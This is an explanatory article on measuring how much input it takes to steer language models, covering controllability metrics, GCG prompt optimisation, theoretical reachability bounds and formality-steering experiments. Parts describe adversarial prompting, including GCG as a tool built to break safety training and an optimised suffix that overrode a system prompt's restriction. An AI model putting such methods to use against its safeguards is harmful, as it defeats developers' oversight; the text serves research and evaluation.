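# The Measured Cost of Steering Language Models with Prompts, Activations and Fine-Tuning

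## What a claim about steering cost has to state

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People who run one can steer it, or change how it behaves without building a new one, by putting instructions or examples in its prompt (the text it receives), adding a vector to the numbers it computes internally, or training it further on a small set of examples. Each method takes some amount of input. Since 2023, a growing group of researchers has tried to measure that amount with ideas from control theory, a branch of engineering used in autopilots and power grids. The measurements interest companies that want their assistants to stay polite and people who want to talk a model out of its safety rules.

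### Where an input enters a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary whose size varies between models. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to treat prompting as a control problem, used the Llama family, whose vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and the Falcon family, with 65,536. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Chat products usually draw at random from the distribution instead, so an experimenter has to count how often a behaviour appears.

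The model turns the incoming tokens into the distribution through layers, a series of processing steps that it runs in a fixed order. At each layer it holds one long list of numbers for every token in the text, and these lists are its activations. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) explains that a layer mixes information across the tokens, then recombines the numbers within each token, and both times adds the result to what was already there. Because the layers work by addition, someone with the right access can also add a steering vector, which is a direction in the activations meant to make a trait more or less likely. In one recipe reviewed in *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter averages a layer's activations over sentences in one style, subtracts the average for other styles, and adds the difference back while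 the model writes. The size of the addition, set by a multiplier, is the steering strength.

The weights, between a billion and a trillion numbers in current models, stay fixed while all this happens. Developers set them in stages. Pretraining on a huge general corpus gives the model most of its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations shapes how it responds, and reinforcement learning then trains it to produce outputs that earn a higher reward score. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches a model to behave as its developer intends and to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can train the weights can fine-tune the model again on a small dataset of their own, which can make its behavior better or worse.

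### Reaching an output, and what it costs

Getting a particular output from a model raises two questions: whether any permitted input produces it, and how small such an input can be. Bhargava and colleagues start with the first question. They fix a starting text, allow prompts in front of it, and define the reachable set as all the outputs that some prompt makes the model produce. They exclude the trivial case in which the input itself contains the answer written out for the model. *GenCtrl* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such tests, distinguishes reachability, which concerns one given starting prompt, from controllability, which concerns all of them. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that under the strict form of controllability, one awkward starting text rules out an output, so they allow a stated fraction of exceptions.

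Knowing only that a target is reachable can be of little use, because the energy required may be very large. For example, a system might have one input u and one output x = b·u, where b is a fixed number and the energy of an input is u². If b = 1, reaching x = 1 takes an input of 1 and an energy of 1. If b = 0.01, it takes an input of 100 and an energy of 10,000. Both systems are controllable, since any nonzero b lets some input reach any target. The energy needed to reach a target x is x²/b², which grows without limit as b approaches zero, even though the system remains controllable until b is exactly zero.

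Control engineers ran into this with large networks. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) describes sets of input points that guarantee full control in theory but often need so much energy that nobody can bring the network to the target in practice. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) discusses the remedy of using a degree of controllability based on energy. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) had already adopted such a measure, the energy needed to reach the worst-placed target. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for linear systems. The worst-case energy for a target at distance one is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the controllability Gramian, a matrix that records how strongly inputs move the system in each direction.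 For x = b·u, the Gramian is the single number b², so the worst-case energy is 1/b², which is again 10,000.

The same survey also describes a study in which Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues used MRI scans to model human brains as networks of 90 regions. After they removed isolated regions, a single region was enough in principle to control each network, but the energy required varied by orders of magnitude depending on which region they chose.

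No language model obeys x = b·u, and a token has no square. What carries over is the need to ask about price separately. (Work on minimum-energy steering does apply the formula itself, to a linear approximation of the activations.)

### The parts of a cost claim

If a vendor claims that twelve tokens are enough to make a customer-service assistant rude, no one can check the claim or compare it with anything, even though it includes a number and a unit.

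A claim about steering cost has to state the target behaviour and the threshold for success. Getting one rude reply in a thousand random samples is a different finding from getting nine in ten with greedy decoding. The claim also has to state how replies are judged, since a grader that marks every curt answer as rude will make rudeness look easier to produce than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) addresses this problem for attack success rates, the share of attempts in which testers get a model to misbehave. It recommends specifying the threat model (who attacks, with what means, and what counts as success), defining exactly which quantity the test estimates, and checking that a reply complying with a test prompt would meet the success criteria. If some of the "harmful" test prompts ask for harmless things, a model that answers them raises the rate without misbehaving.

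Token counts are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes exactly 16 bits, while a vocabulary of 30,000 takes just under 15, and the two vocabularies also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Bhargava and colleagues say that differences in tokenizers make it harder to compare their own scores across model families. Task complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that reaches a given score, is one attempt at a shared unit. The choice of scale also changes the result. If the example above had measured steering cost by the size of u instead of its square, the harder system's cost would have been 100 times the easier one's, not 10,000 times. A steering vector's length means little without the typical size of the activations at that layer for comparison, and adding the vector at every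 token is a larger intervention than adding it once.

A claim about steering cost has to state the limit on input that the experimenters set, as well as the unit. A figure of "twelve" might be that limit, or it might be the average over the attempts that worked. If four attempts in ten failed at every length, an average over the other six leaves those failures out. K-epsilon controllability accounts for them by giving both the limit, k tokens, and the largest fraction of targets, epsilon, that may remain out of reach within it.

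A claim about steering cost also has to state how much collateral damage was allowed, because if any amount is acceptable, the cost hardly measures how resistant the behaviour is to change. An assistant steered to be rude may also become wrong or incoherent. Nosrati and colleagues warn that activation steering degrades coherence when it is too strong. For direct edits to the weights, they list the usual tests: the edit has to work on the example it was made for, extend to related inputs, and leave unrelated ones unchanged. Those tests would suit the other methods too.

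A claim about steering cost has to state who can supply the input. The prompts that Bhargava and colleagues searched for go before the starting text, roughly where a developer puts standing instructions. A customer can type only after those instructions, and twelve tokens that work before the starting text may not work there. Steering vectors need access to the running model's internals, and fine-tuning needs the weights or a service that trains them on the customer's behalf. The twelve-token finding is a fault to repair if any customer can insert the tokens, but only a curiosity if no one but the vendor's own engineers can.

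Finally, the claim has to state how the vendor found the tokens. If an algorithm selected them from thousands of candidates, the result concerns the best input anyone could find, while a result from the first thing an employee thought to type is weak evidence about ordinary inputs.

A version that another laboratory could test might read: "For each of 200 logged customer questions, an optimiser with access to the weights tried up to 26,000 strings of at most twelve tokens, placed after the question. In 90% of cases it found one that made the greedy reply rude, as judged by two human graders, while the facts in the reply stayed correct." This is much clumsier than the original claim. It is also weaker than a casual reader would have assumed, because the strings differ from question to question, and a single string that worked on all 200 would be far more troubling.

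### Input cost and search cost

Input cost is the amount of input that produces the stated change. Search cost is the computing, queries or expert time spent finding an input that works. The two can differ greatly.

Bhargava and colleagues' experiments show how much computation it can take to find a steering prompt of at most ten tokens. For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards, one token at a time, trying every entry in the vocabulary at each step. For a Falcon model, this took 65,536 model evaluations per added token. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that other researchers had designed to break safety training. GCG starts from random tokens and uses the model's gradients to list 128 promising replacements for each position. It then tries 768 variants of the prompt, each with one token swapped, keeps the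 best, and repeats. Over 34 rounds, it uses about 26,000 evaluations to find one prompt that steers one starting text to one output token. A run took roughly two minutes on a single data-centre GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters, and four to eight minutes on four such GPUs for one with 40 billion. If GCG kept failing, the procedure ran it afresh at lengths of four, six, eight and ten tokens before giving up, using some 104,000 evaluations in all.

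The opposite also happens. A page of plain instructions is a large input by token count, and a competent writer may get it right at the first attempt. Each kind of input splits in its own way:

| Input | Where it acts | Input cost | Search cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Token sequence | Number of tokens | Writing and trying requests, or running an optimiser | While the text remains in the prompt |
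| Steering vector | Activations at chosen layers | Steering strength | Collecting contrasting examples; choosing layer and strength | While someone keeps adding it |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Number of training examples | Writing or selecting examples; trial training runs | Until someone changes the weights again |

The search compute per question also depends on how often the resulting string can be reused. A string that works on many questions has to be found only once, and anyone who copies it afterwards only needs compute to process its tokens. If a string works on only one question, all of the search compute counts toward that question.

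### Why a failed search proves little

An input that works sets an upper limit on the minimum steering cost. If twelve tokens make the assistant rude under the stated conditions, the minimum is twelve tokens or fewer, and a better search can only lower that limit.

A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When the procedure of Bhargava and colleagues runs out of prompt lengths to try, it returns the message "Failed to establish reachability", which does not mean that the output is unreachable. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, and one GCG run tries about 26,000 of them. The gradients make these much better than random picks, but don't guarantee that a working prompt is among them. Bhargava and colleagues therefore present the outputs they reached as a lower bound on the reachable set.

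An attacker needs only one input that makes the model misbehave usefully, so can act on an upper limit on the input size required. An overseer, meaning a developer, deployer or evaluator who needs good behaviour on every input that matters, would like a lower limit, a size below which no input causes misbehaviour. Searching cannot establish that limit without trying every permitted input.

A proof could show that no prompt of a given length produces a target output. Bhargava and colleagues proved this kind of limit for a single attention layer, the component that moves information between tokens. The text already in place contributes to the layer's output, and part of that contribution may point away from the desired output. If this part is larger than k added tokens of limited size could cancel, no prompt of k tokens reaches the target. The limit on what the added tokens can cancel grows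 in proportion to k, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. The theorem covers only one layer, and Bhargava and colleagues leave open the case of a full model, which stacks dozens of layers with nonlinear steps in between.

Sampling can give a statistical guarantee instead. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's method, the tester divides the range of an output feature, such as formality, into cells, runs the model on randomly drawn inputs, and records which cells the outputs fall in. By their formula, with ten cells, 104 runs are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every cell that at least one input in twenty reaches. That guarantee is useful to a deployer who wants to know what ordinary requests can do. It doesn't cover a string that random sampling would find once in a million tries, and an optimiser such as GCG is designed to find such strings.

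## Measuring which outputs a short prompt can reach

One string that works on one question is little evidence of how a model behaves in general, so Bhargava and colleagues ran the same kind of search on thousands of targets and counted the failures. The failure rate ranged from about 1% to more than half, depending mostly on which of three rules they used to pick the targets.

### From a starting text to the shortest prefix

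Each trial pairs a starting text from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with one target token. Suppose the text is "The ship left the harbour at" and the target is "banana". The search looks for a prefix, a string placed before the starting text, that makes "banana" the model's most likely next token. It tries increasingly long prefixes, stops at the first success and records the length. If it finds no such prefix of ten tokens or fewer, the trial counts as a failure.

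The search does not test prefixes of five, seven or nine tokens, so when it records a length of six, a prefix of five might also work. The prefix may also contain any token in the vocabulary, including the target. Bhargava and colleagues rule out only inputs that take the place of the output, so if the target is "banana", a prefix that repeats the word a few times would be valid.

The score they compute from these trials is k-epsilon controllability. Write R_k(x₀) for the reachable set of a starting text x₀ when prompts have at most k tokens, and let D be a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), each a starting text and a target. A model is k-ε controllable with respect to D if, for a pair drawn at random from D,

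Pr[ y ∉ R_k(x₀) ] ≤ ε.

If a search limited to prompts of ten tokens fails on 30 of a dataset's 1,000 pairs, then k is 10 and the model is controllable on that dataset with ε = 0.03. The search may have missed prompts that work for some of the 30, so the true ε may be smaller. Controllability depends on both the model and the dataset, so a reported figure can't be interpreted without knowing which dataset was used.

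### Three sets of targets

In the largest dataset, each starting text was 8 to 32 tokens from an article, and the target was the token that came next. For another, Bhargava and colleagues took 25 starting texts and used as targets the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities after each. For the hardest, they drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so a token the model considered nearly impossible was as likely to be drawn as the most probable one. The numbers after the model names give the parameters in billions.

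| Targets | Model | Pairs | Reached with ten tokens or fewer | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% | 0.0284 |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% | 0.0136 |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% | 0.0300 |
| 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% | 0.1061 |
| 75 likeliest tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% | 0.1451 |
| 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% | 0.1429 |
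| Uniform over the vocabulary | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% | 0.5357 |

The 97% figure covers the targets that need the least steering. Models are pretrained to predict the next token, so many of these targets already ranked at or near the top of the model's predictions. The paper's abstract reports the 97% and 85% figures but not the 46%. The order of the models also changes with the targets. Llama-7b did best on true next tokens but narrowly worst on the 75 most likely tokens.

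If the 616 uniform pairs are independent, the sampling error on the 46% is about four percentage points either way. The error on the 89% is harder to estimate because its 1,875 pairs share only 25 starting texts, and a few of those texts could account for many of the 199 failures.

When Bhargava and colleagues plotted ε on a logarithmic scale against k, the points fell roughly on a straight line, which means that each extra token of permitted length removed about the same share of the remaining failures. Some of this decline may come from repeated attempts, because the optimiser starts afresh at each longer length and so makes more attempts in total for longer limits. Extending the line to estimate ε at twenty tokens may therefore be unreliable. Running the same number of searches at every length would separate the effect of prompt length from that of repeated attempts.

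All three models date from 2023 and are base models, with pretraining but no later training to follow instructions or refuse requests. There seems to be no direct replication on a chat model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *GenCtrl*, tests ordinary requests rather than optimised prefixes. A chat model could score higher or lower than these base models. It will usually obey "Reply with the word banana", which a base model may continue as if it were a line in a story, so many targets should be easier to reach. Safety training might make others harder. The 97% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current assistant.

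### A token's rank and its price

Before any prefix is added, the model's next-token distribution ranks every token in the vocabulary. Among the uniformly sampled targets that the search reached, Bhargava and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's initial rank and the length of the prefix needed to make it the most likely token. The required lengths were spread about evenly over the ranks, and prefixes of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

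Rank still matters for whether the search succeeds. With Falcon-7b, the success rate fell from 89% for the 75 likeliest tokens to 46% for tokens from the whole vocabulary. The flat relation between rank and prompt length holds only among the successes, and it leaves out the 330 targets for which the search found no prompt of ten tokens or fewer. If low-ranked tokens are over-represented among those 330, a plot that included them would slope. The recorded lengths are also noisy, because a target is recorded as needing six tokens if the optimiser happens to miss a four-token prompt that works, and this noise weakens any correlation.

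The target's probability before steering was no better than its rank as a guide to how long a prefix was needed. Bhargava and colleagues compared prefix length with the model's loss on the target, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, and found that loss was a poor predictor. The exception was that targets with very low loss, meaning high probability, never needed a long prefix. A developer who finds that a model almost never produces some word in ordinary use therefore still knows little about how many tokens it would take to make the model produce it.

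### What one attention layer cannot do

Bhargava and colleagues' proof for a single attention layer, the Self-Attention Control Theorem, gives a formula for what k added tokens can cancel. An attention layer computes, for each token, a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens in the text. Fix a starting text of m tokens and a desired output Y*, which has one row for each of those tokens. No prompt of k tokens can make the layer produce Y* if, for any row i,

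‖Y⊥ⁱ‖ > k·γᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α·σ_v·M_u / gᵢ and α = σ_q·σ_key·M_u·M_x / √d_key.

- Y⊥ⁱ is the part of the layer's output, for the starting text alone, that lies at right angles to the desired output. The length of this misaligned part is ‖Y⊥ⁱ‖.
- M_u and M_x are the lengths of the longest vectors among the prompt tokens and the starting tokens.
- σ_v is the most that the layer's value matrix, which produces the content that attention passes along, can stretch a vector. The product σ_v·M_u therefore caps the content that one prompt token can supply.
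- σ_q and σ_key are the same maximum stretch for the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, and d_key is the length of a key vector. Together they give α, the highest score any prompt token could get, and e^α is the largest weight before the layer rescales the weights to sum to one.
- gᵢ is the total weight, also before rescaling, that token i gives to the starting text.

If the misaligned part has length 3 and γ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5 with five prompt tokens, so the target is provably unreachable. With six tokens, the two sides are equal and the theorem no longer applies, though the target may still be unreachable.

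The limit grows in proportion to k because of the rescaling. Each added token supplies content and also takes weight away from the starting text, which shrinks the misaligned part. Both effects have the same total weight in the denominator, so it cancels and leaves k·γ. A larger g makes γ smaller and rules out more targets. The paper's appendix suggests the opposite, but that does not follow from the formula. Since g is a sum over the m starting tokens, a longer starting text tends to raise it. The experiments used starting texts of at most 32 tokens.

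The bound can be very loose because it assumes that queries and keys line up in the worst possible way. This assumption enters γ through an exponential, so an α of 10 multiplies γ by about 22,000. Bhargava and colleagues note that the estimate is tight only in special cases. The theorem also leaves out residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Finally, it concerns one exact direction for the output vectors, whereas a model emits "banana" whenever its final vector falls in the large region where "banana" scores highest.

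In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. They proved that standard attention on its own can leave a substantial set of outputs unreachable. But every output becomes reachable if the network normalises the layer's input first and then adds the original input back through a residual connection, as most current language models do. Normalisation keeps the layer's contribution below some fixed size, while the input that bypasses the layer can be arbitrarily large. For any desired output, a fixed-point theorem then guarantees an input that, added to the layer's contribution, gives that output. A stack of such layers can also reach every output.

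This does not mean that a prompt can produce any output, because the proof needs free choice of the input vectors at every position, including those of the starting text. A person typing a prompt can choose only from the fixed list of vectors that stand for tokens. By choosing vectors freely, Jiang and Haghtalab got the older model GPT-2 to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that it could not have seen in training. They say that their theorems do not directly cover attacks through prompts. A full model may therefore be able to produce outputs that one attention layer cannot, but there may be no prompt that produces some of the outputs that free vectors can.

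### More outputs than prompts

For longer outputs, counting gives a limit that holds for every model, however many layers it has. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and prompts of at most two tokens, there are 111 possible prompts (100 with two tokens, ten with one token and one empty). Under greedy decoding with a fixed starting text, each prompt leads to exactly one output. The prompts can therefore reach at most 111 of the 1,000 possible three-token outputs, and at most 111 of the million possible six-token outputs.

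A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k prompts of exactly k tokens, so these prompts can reach at most V^k outputs. There are V^n possible outputs of n tokens, so the reachable share is at most V^(k−n). Including shorter prompts hardly changes this when V is large. With Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 65,536 of the possible eleven-token outputs. A better optimiser cannot raise this limit, because it comes from counting all possible prompts.

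Random sampling raises the limit but does not remove it. Suppose a prompt reaches an output if it produces that output with a probability of at least 10%. Each prompt can then reach up to ten outputs, since probabilities sum to one, and the 111 prompts can reach at most 1,110. This limit is high enough to allow every three-token output, but it still excludes nearly all six-token ones. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. For any model of the standard type and any question, if prompts are limited to a fixed fraction of the answer's length, even one just below 1, then some answers of every sufficiently large length cannot be reached.

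A shortage of prompts cannot explain the failures on single-token targets, because there are as many one-token prompts as one-token targets, and vastly more ten-token prompts. Either something in the model made the 330 uniform targets that the search missed unreachable, or they were reachable and the search failed to find the right prompts.

Comparing the number of short prompts with the number of long outputs also doesn't show which long outputs are unreachable. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so short prompts could miss almost all of them and still reach every sentence anyone would want. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 is a few tokens long and produces thousands of tokens of output.

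### Targets of a whole sentence

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measures how short a prompt can be and still produce a particular sentence, which the single-token test doesn't show. Its purpose is to find out which texts a model has memorised. The adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the target divided by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly under greedy decoding. If the shortest prompt for a 12-token sentence has four tokens, the ratio is 3. The search starts with five random tokens, which the GCG optimiser then adjusts. After a success it tries again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more. It may miss a shorter prompt that works, so the true ratio may be higher.

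The experiments mostly used Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, the optimiser never found a prompt shorter than the string. This is expected, because there are too few shorter prompts to produce most strings. The optimiser also never found a shorter prompt for sentences from news articles published after the models' training, which the same argument doesn't explain, because news sentences are far from random. It could still elicit such texts, but only with prompts at least as long as the texts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reproduced almost half of a set of famous quotations from prompts shorter than the quotations.

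In one example, adding two optimised tokens after the request "Give me a famous quote" was enough to make Llama-2-7B-chat produce a particular 16-word quotation. When a system prompt told the model to abstain from giving famous quotes, it refused the plain request, but an optimised suffix of nearly the same length made it produce the quotation again. Two tokens is a small number, but it excludes the request itself, which did much to elicit the quotation.

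Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 2 13B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* and found a less clear contrast between old quotations and new sentences. A 14-token prompt elicited a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a ratio of 1.21. But a 22-token prompt also elicited a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained, a ratio of 1.05. The prompt for the new remark contained several of its words. The optimiser does not prevent such leaks, and Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for every token that the prompt shares with the target.

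Cooper and colleagues had to soften the success criterion to get these results. In 11 of 16 runs, the released code marked a prompt as successful although the model did not produce the target when generating text. The code feeds the whole target to the model and checks that each token would have been the top choice given the ones before it. The search stops as soon as every token passes, often by a small margin, so tiny numerical differences during generation can change one token and therefore the ones after it. A single-token target has only one position where this can happen. Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token (a geometric mean). For 23 tokens, that guarantees a probability of only 0.9²³, or about 9%, for the whole sentence. A report of what it takes to produce a sentence should include how often the model generates it from the finished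 prompt.

A prompt can make a model output a text by including the text and asking for a copy. Cooper and colleagues tested this with 50-token passages on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. It copied about 70% of 3,000 passages from its training data word for word, and about 71% of 3,000 passages not in that data. When copying works, the prompt needs to be only as long as the text plus a short instruction. Almost no string can be produced by a prompt much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short prompts than long strings. The exceptions are the rare strings that a model has memorised or can largely predict by itself.

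### Hard prompts in theory

The paper by Yu and colleagues contains the most general results so far on hard prompts, their term for prompts made of actual tokens instead of freely chosen vectors. They prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer under greedy decoding, as long as the maximum prompt length is at most polynomial in the answer's length. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. No known optimiser can therefore be both fast and reliable on all models. The proof does not show that the search is hard on Falcon or any other trained model, because it uses models specially built so that finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle.

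They also prove that if an answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the average loss per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it. As the answer grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text that attention averages over, and its effect on later tokens fades. The theorem doesn't give a practical length at which this begins, because the threshold depends on the model.

The result offers less protection than it seems to, because a prompt can change behaviour a lot while barely changing the average loss. The loss on each token is calculated given the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose a prompt changes the first word of a reply from "No" to "Sure", and a thousand tokens of compliance follow. After "Sure" and the first few sentences, the rest may be quite predictable without the prompt, so the average loss hardly moves even though the reply has changed completely.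 A single token at the start of an answer can therefore matter more than the single-token experiments might suggest.

Prompts far longer than the answer have a different problem. Yu and colleagues prove that such prompts can outweigh the question, so that the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least for some models and tasks.

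Bhargava and colleagues searched for a new prefix for every pair, so their figures don't measure how well one prompt works across many questions. Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about prompts tuned on a sample of questions. It bounds the gap between a prompt's success rate on the sample and its rate on all questions of the same kind. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, a ten-token prompt from Falcon's vocabulary needs about 96,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a gap of at most ten percentage points. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every ten-token prompt the search might have picked. A tester who fixes the prompt first and then tries it on fresh questions needs only about 185 for the same precision, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

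### Strange strings and plain words

The prefixes that optimisers find usually look like gibberish, mixing word fragments, stray punctuation and several alphabets. Their length is a fair measure of how much input steering requires only if every token is needed. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested this by replacing one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. It generally changed more for optimised prompts than for natural ones, which suggests that the odd-looking tokens all contribute.

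*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a study of six models, reports that a small but consistent share of the tokens can be removed without loss, probably because the optimiser has to fill a fixed number of places. The rest are either keywords loosely connected to the output or fillers that unrelated tokens can replace. The two findings are compatible if a filler's place has to hold a real token but not a particular one. The removable tokens are another reason to treat each length that Bhargava and colleagues recorded as an upper limit, especially six, eight and ten, where the search had skipped the length just below.

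Developers and ordinary users write prompts in sentences, and the shortest sentence that works may be much longer than the shortest string that does. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) looked for short prompts in natural language by having a language model condense 60 prompts with an average of 128 words. The model did this in response to a direct request, through an evolutionary search that keeps the best candidates, or after reinforcement learning on the task. On the instruction-following models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, the condensed prompts averaged between 4% and 25% of the original length in characters. Answers to the condensed prompts scored 0.88 to 0.90 for similarity with the original answers on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning and has a maximum of about 1.

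At 4%, a prompt of 128 words shrinks to about five. Five words can name a topic but can't carry the constraints and background of a detailed request, so the answer can only be loosely similar. Juston and colleagues do not report how two answers to unrelated prompts would score, and without that baseline a score of 0.88 is hard to interpret. Language models also wrote the original prompts, following an instruction to write open-ended questions with context "so that it could be minimized". This instruction may have added the padding that the method then removed. The experiment makes it plausible that much of a long prompt is unnecessary when a roughly similar answer is enough. Finding the shortest plain request that produces an exact behaviour would require a pass-or-fail test of each reply, such as whether it contains the required warning or gives the right dose.

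## Measuring how reliably ordinary requests steer a model

A developer who wants formal replies writes an ordinary request such as "Please be formal", and needs to know how often such requests work. The 97% success rate of Bhargava and colleagues' optimiser doesn't measure this. It counts a token as reached even if only one prompt in a billion would have produced it, and that prompt can be a string of word fragments.

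*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by giving people targets that a model had already produced, so every target was within the model's range. Five language models from 2024 rewrote news headlines in particular styles. Each participant saw an original headline and its rewrite, and had five attempts to make the same model produce the rewrite again. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the rewrite, which made the task harder than normal use. Separate raters were "very satisfied" with the results only 17% of the time, and they preferred a participant's last attempt to the first only about half the time, no better than chance.

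In a larger experiment with image generators, participants' best attempts did improve on their first. A language model that reworded the first prompt without seeing the target achieved 52% of that improvement in the same number of tries. About half of the improvement therefore came from having several attempts rather than from skill at steering.

### A conversation as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues built *GenCtrl* to measure, with a statistical guarantee, what ordinary requests can make a model do. They treat a conversation as a control process that begins with a text x₀. At each turn the user supplies an input u, the model replies with a text x, and a fixed function h maps the reply to a value y = h(x), such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. The method uses only inputs and measured outputs, so it applies to any model, and in principle to steering vectors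 as well as prompts.

The reachable set here consists of measured values instead of texts, and the inputs may span several turns. A value belongs to the controllable set if it is reachable from all but at most a fraction α of the starting texts. Suppose three of four starting texts can lead to a five-word sentence. Then a length of five is in the controllable set at α = 0.25 but not at α = 0.1.

As in Amo Alonso and Pavone's method, the tester draws inputs at random and divides a continuous measure into cells, here called bins. Categories such as "even" and "odd" already work as bins. The guarantee covers only bins where at least a fraction p of conversations end.

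### How many conversations the guarantee takes

For one starting text and N bins, the number of conversations m has to satisfy

m ≥ max( N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p) ),

where δ_R is the accepted chance of missing a bin that should count. A single conversation misses a bin of probability p with a chance of 1 − p, so m independent conversations all miss it with a chance of (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ_R and solving for m gives the formula. Ten bins, with both p and δ_R at 0.05, require the 104 runs mentioned earlier.

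Cheng and colleagues checked this number on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the true distribution. Over 200 runs, the procedure met the guaranteed 95% with 104 samples, though about 40 would have been enough.

To estimate the controllable set, the tester repeats the procedure for k starting texts and keeps only the bins that all of them reached. The number of starting texts has to satisfy

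k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α).

Here ε is the tolerated error from bins that stay in the estimate even though too few starting texts can reach them, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that error. The formula works because, with α = 0.1, a bin that fewer than 90% of starting texts can reach has less than a 0.9^k chance of staying in the estimate after k random draws. Setting both ε and δ_C to 0.05 then gives k = 57.

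Together, these two results give an overall confidence of about 5%, not 95%. Each of the 57 reachable sets has its own 5% chance of being incomplete, so the overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, or 0.95 × 0.95^57. Reaching 95% requires a much smaller δ_R, which increases m only modestly because m grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_R. The last row of the table shows the settings in *GenCtrl*, whose software searches for the combination that needs the fewest samples while keeping overall confidence at 95%.

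| Error per reachable set (δ_R) | Conversations per starting text (m) | Starting texts (k) | Total conversations | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 57 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.0005 | 194 | 57 | 11,058 | 92% |
| about 0.0003 | 204 | 61 | 12,444 | 95% |

The estimate keeps only the bins that every sampled starting text reached, which is stricter than the definition of the controllable set. At α = 0.1, a bin that 95% of starting texts can reach belongs to the set, but the chance that all 61 sampled texts reach it is 0.95^61, or about 4%. *GenCtrl* states that the estimate never leaves out a member of the set, but this holds only if α is zero. Full coverage is therefore strong evidence of controllability, but incomplete coverage may be due to just one or two starting texts. Reporting the share of starting texts that reached each bin would show whether this is the case.

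### Formality on request

For their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues drew 61 conversation openings from another language model. After each opening, they made 204 requests for a story with a random formality between 0% and 100%. The models used greedy decoding, and a separate neural network scored the replies. If a reply missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the target score, the reply's score and whether the reply had been too formal or too informal. Each conversation ran for up to five turns.

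Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the full range, and all of them leaned towards formal text. The researchers then added five sample sentences labelled from 0% to 100% formal. By the fifth turn, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range and SmolLM3-3B covered 0.57 of it. The examples helped Qwen and Gemma more than the feedback did, since both covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns without them. SmolLM3 got more from the feedback than from the examples.

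A model can reach full coverage with only five well-placed scores, because each score counts as covering everything within 0.1 on either side. The sample sentences had labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A model that simply copied them would cover 80% of the range if the scorer agreed with the labels. Qwen did something close to this in the published transcripts, picking the example nearest to the request and changing a few words. When asked for 25.65%, it wrote a variation on "Wow I'm so tired" that scored 12.27%, and after one correction it reached 25.24%.

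Feedback often made the models overshoot, even though they knew both the target and their last score. In other conversations, the model got stuck. When asked for 96.31%, for example, Qwen gave four replies that all scored between 99.6% and 99.8%, and its fifth reply was identical to its second.

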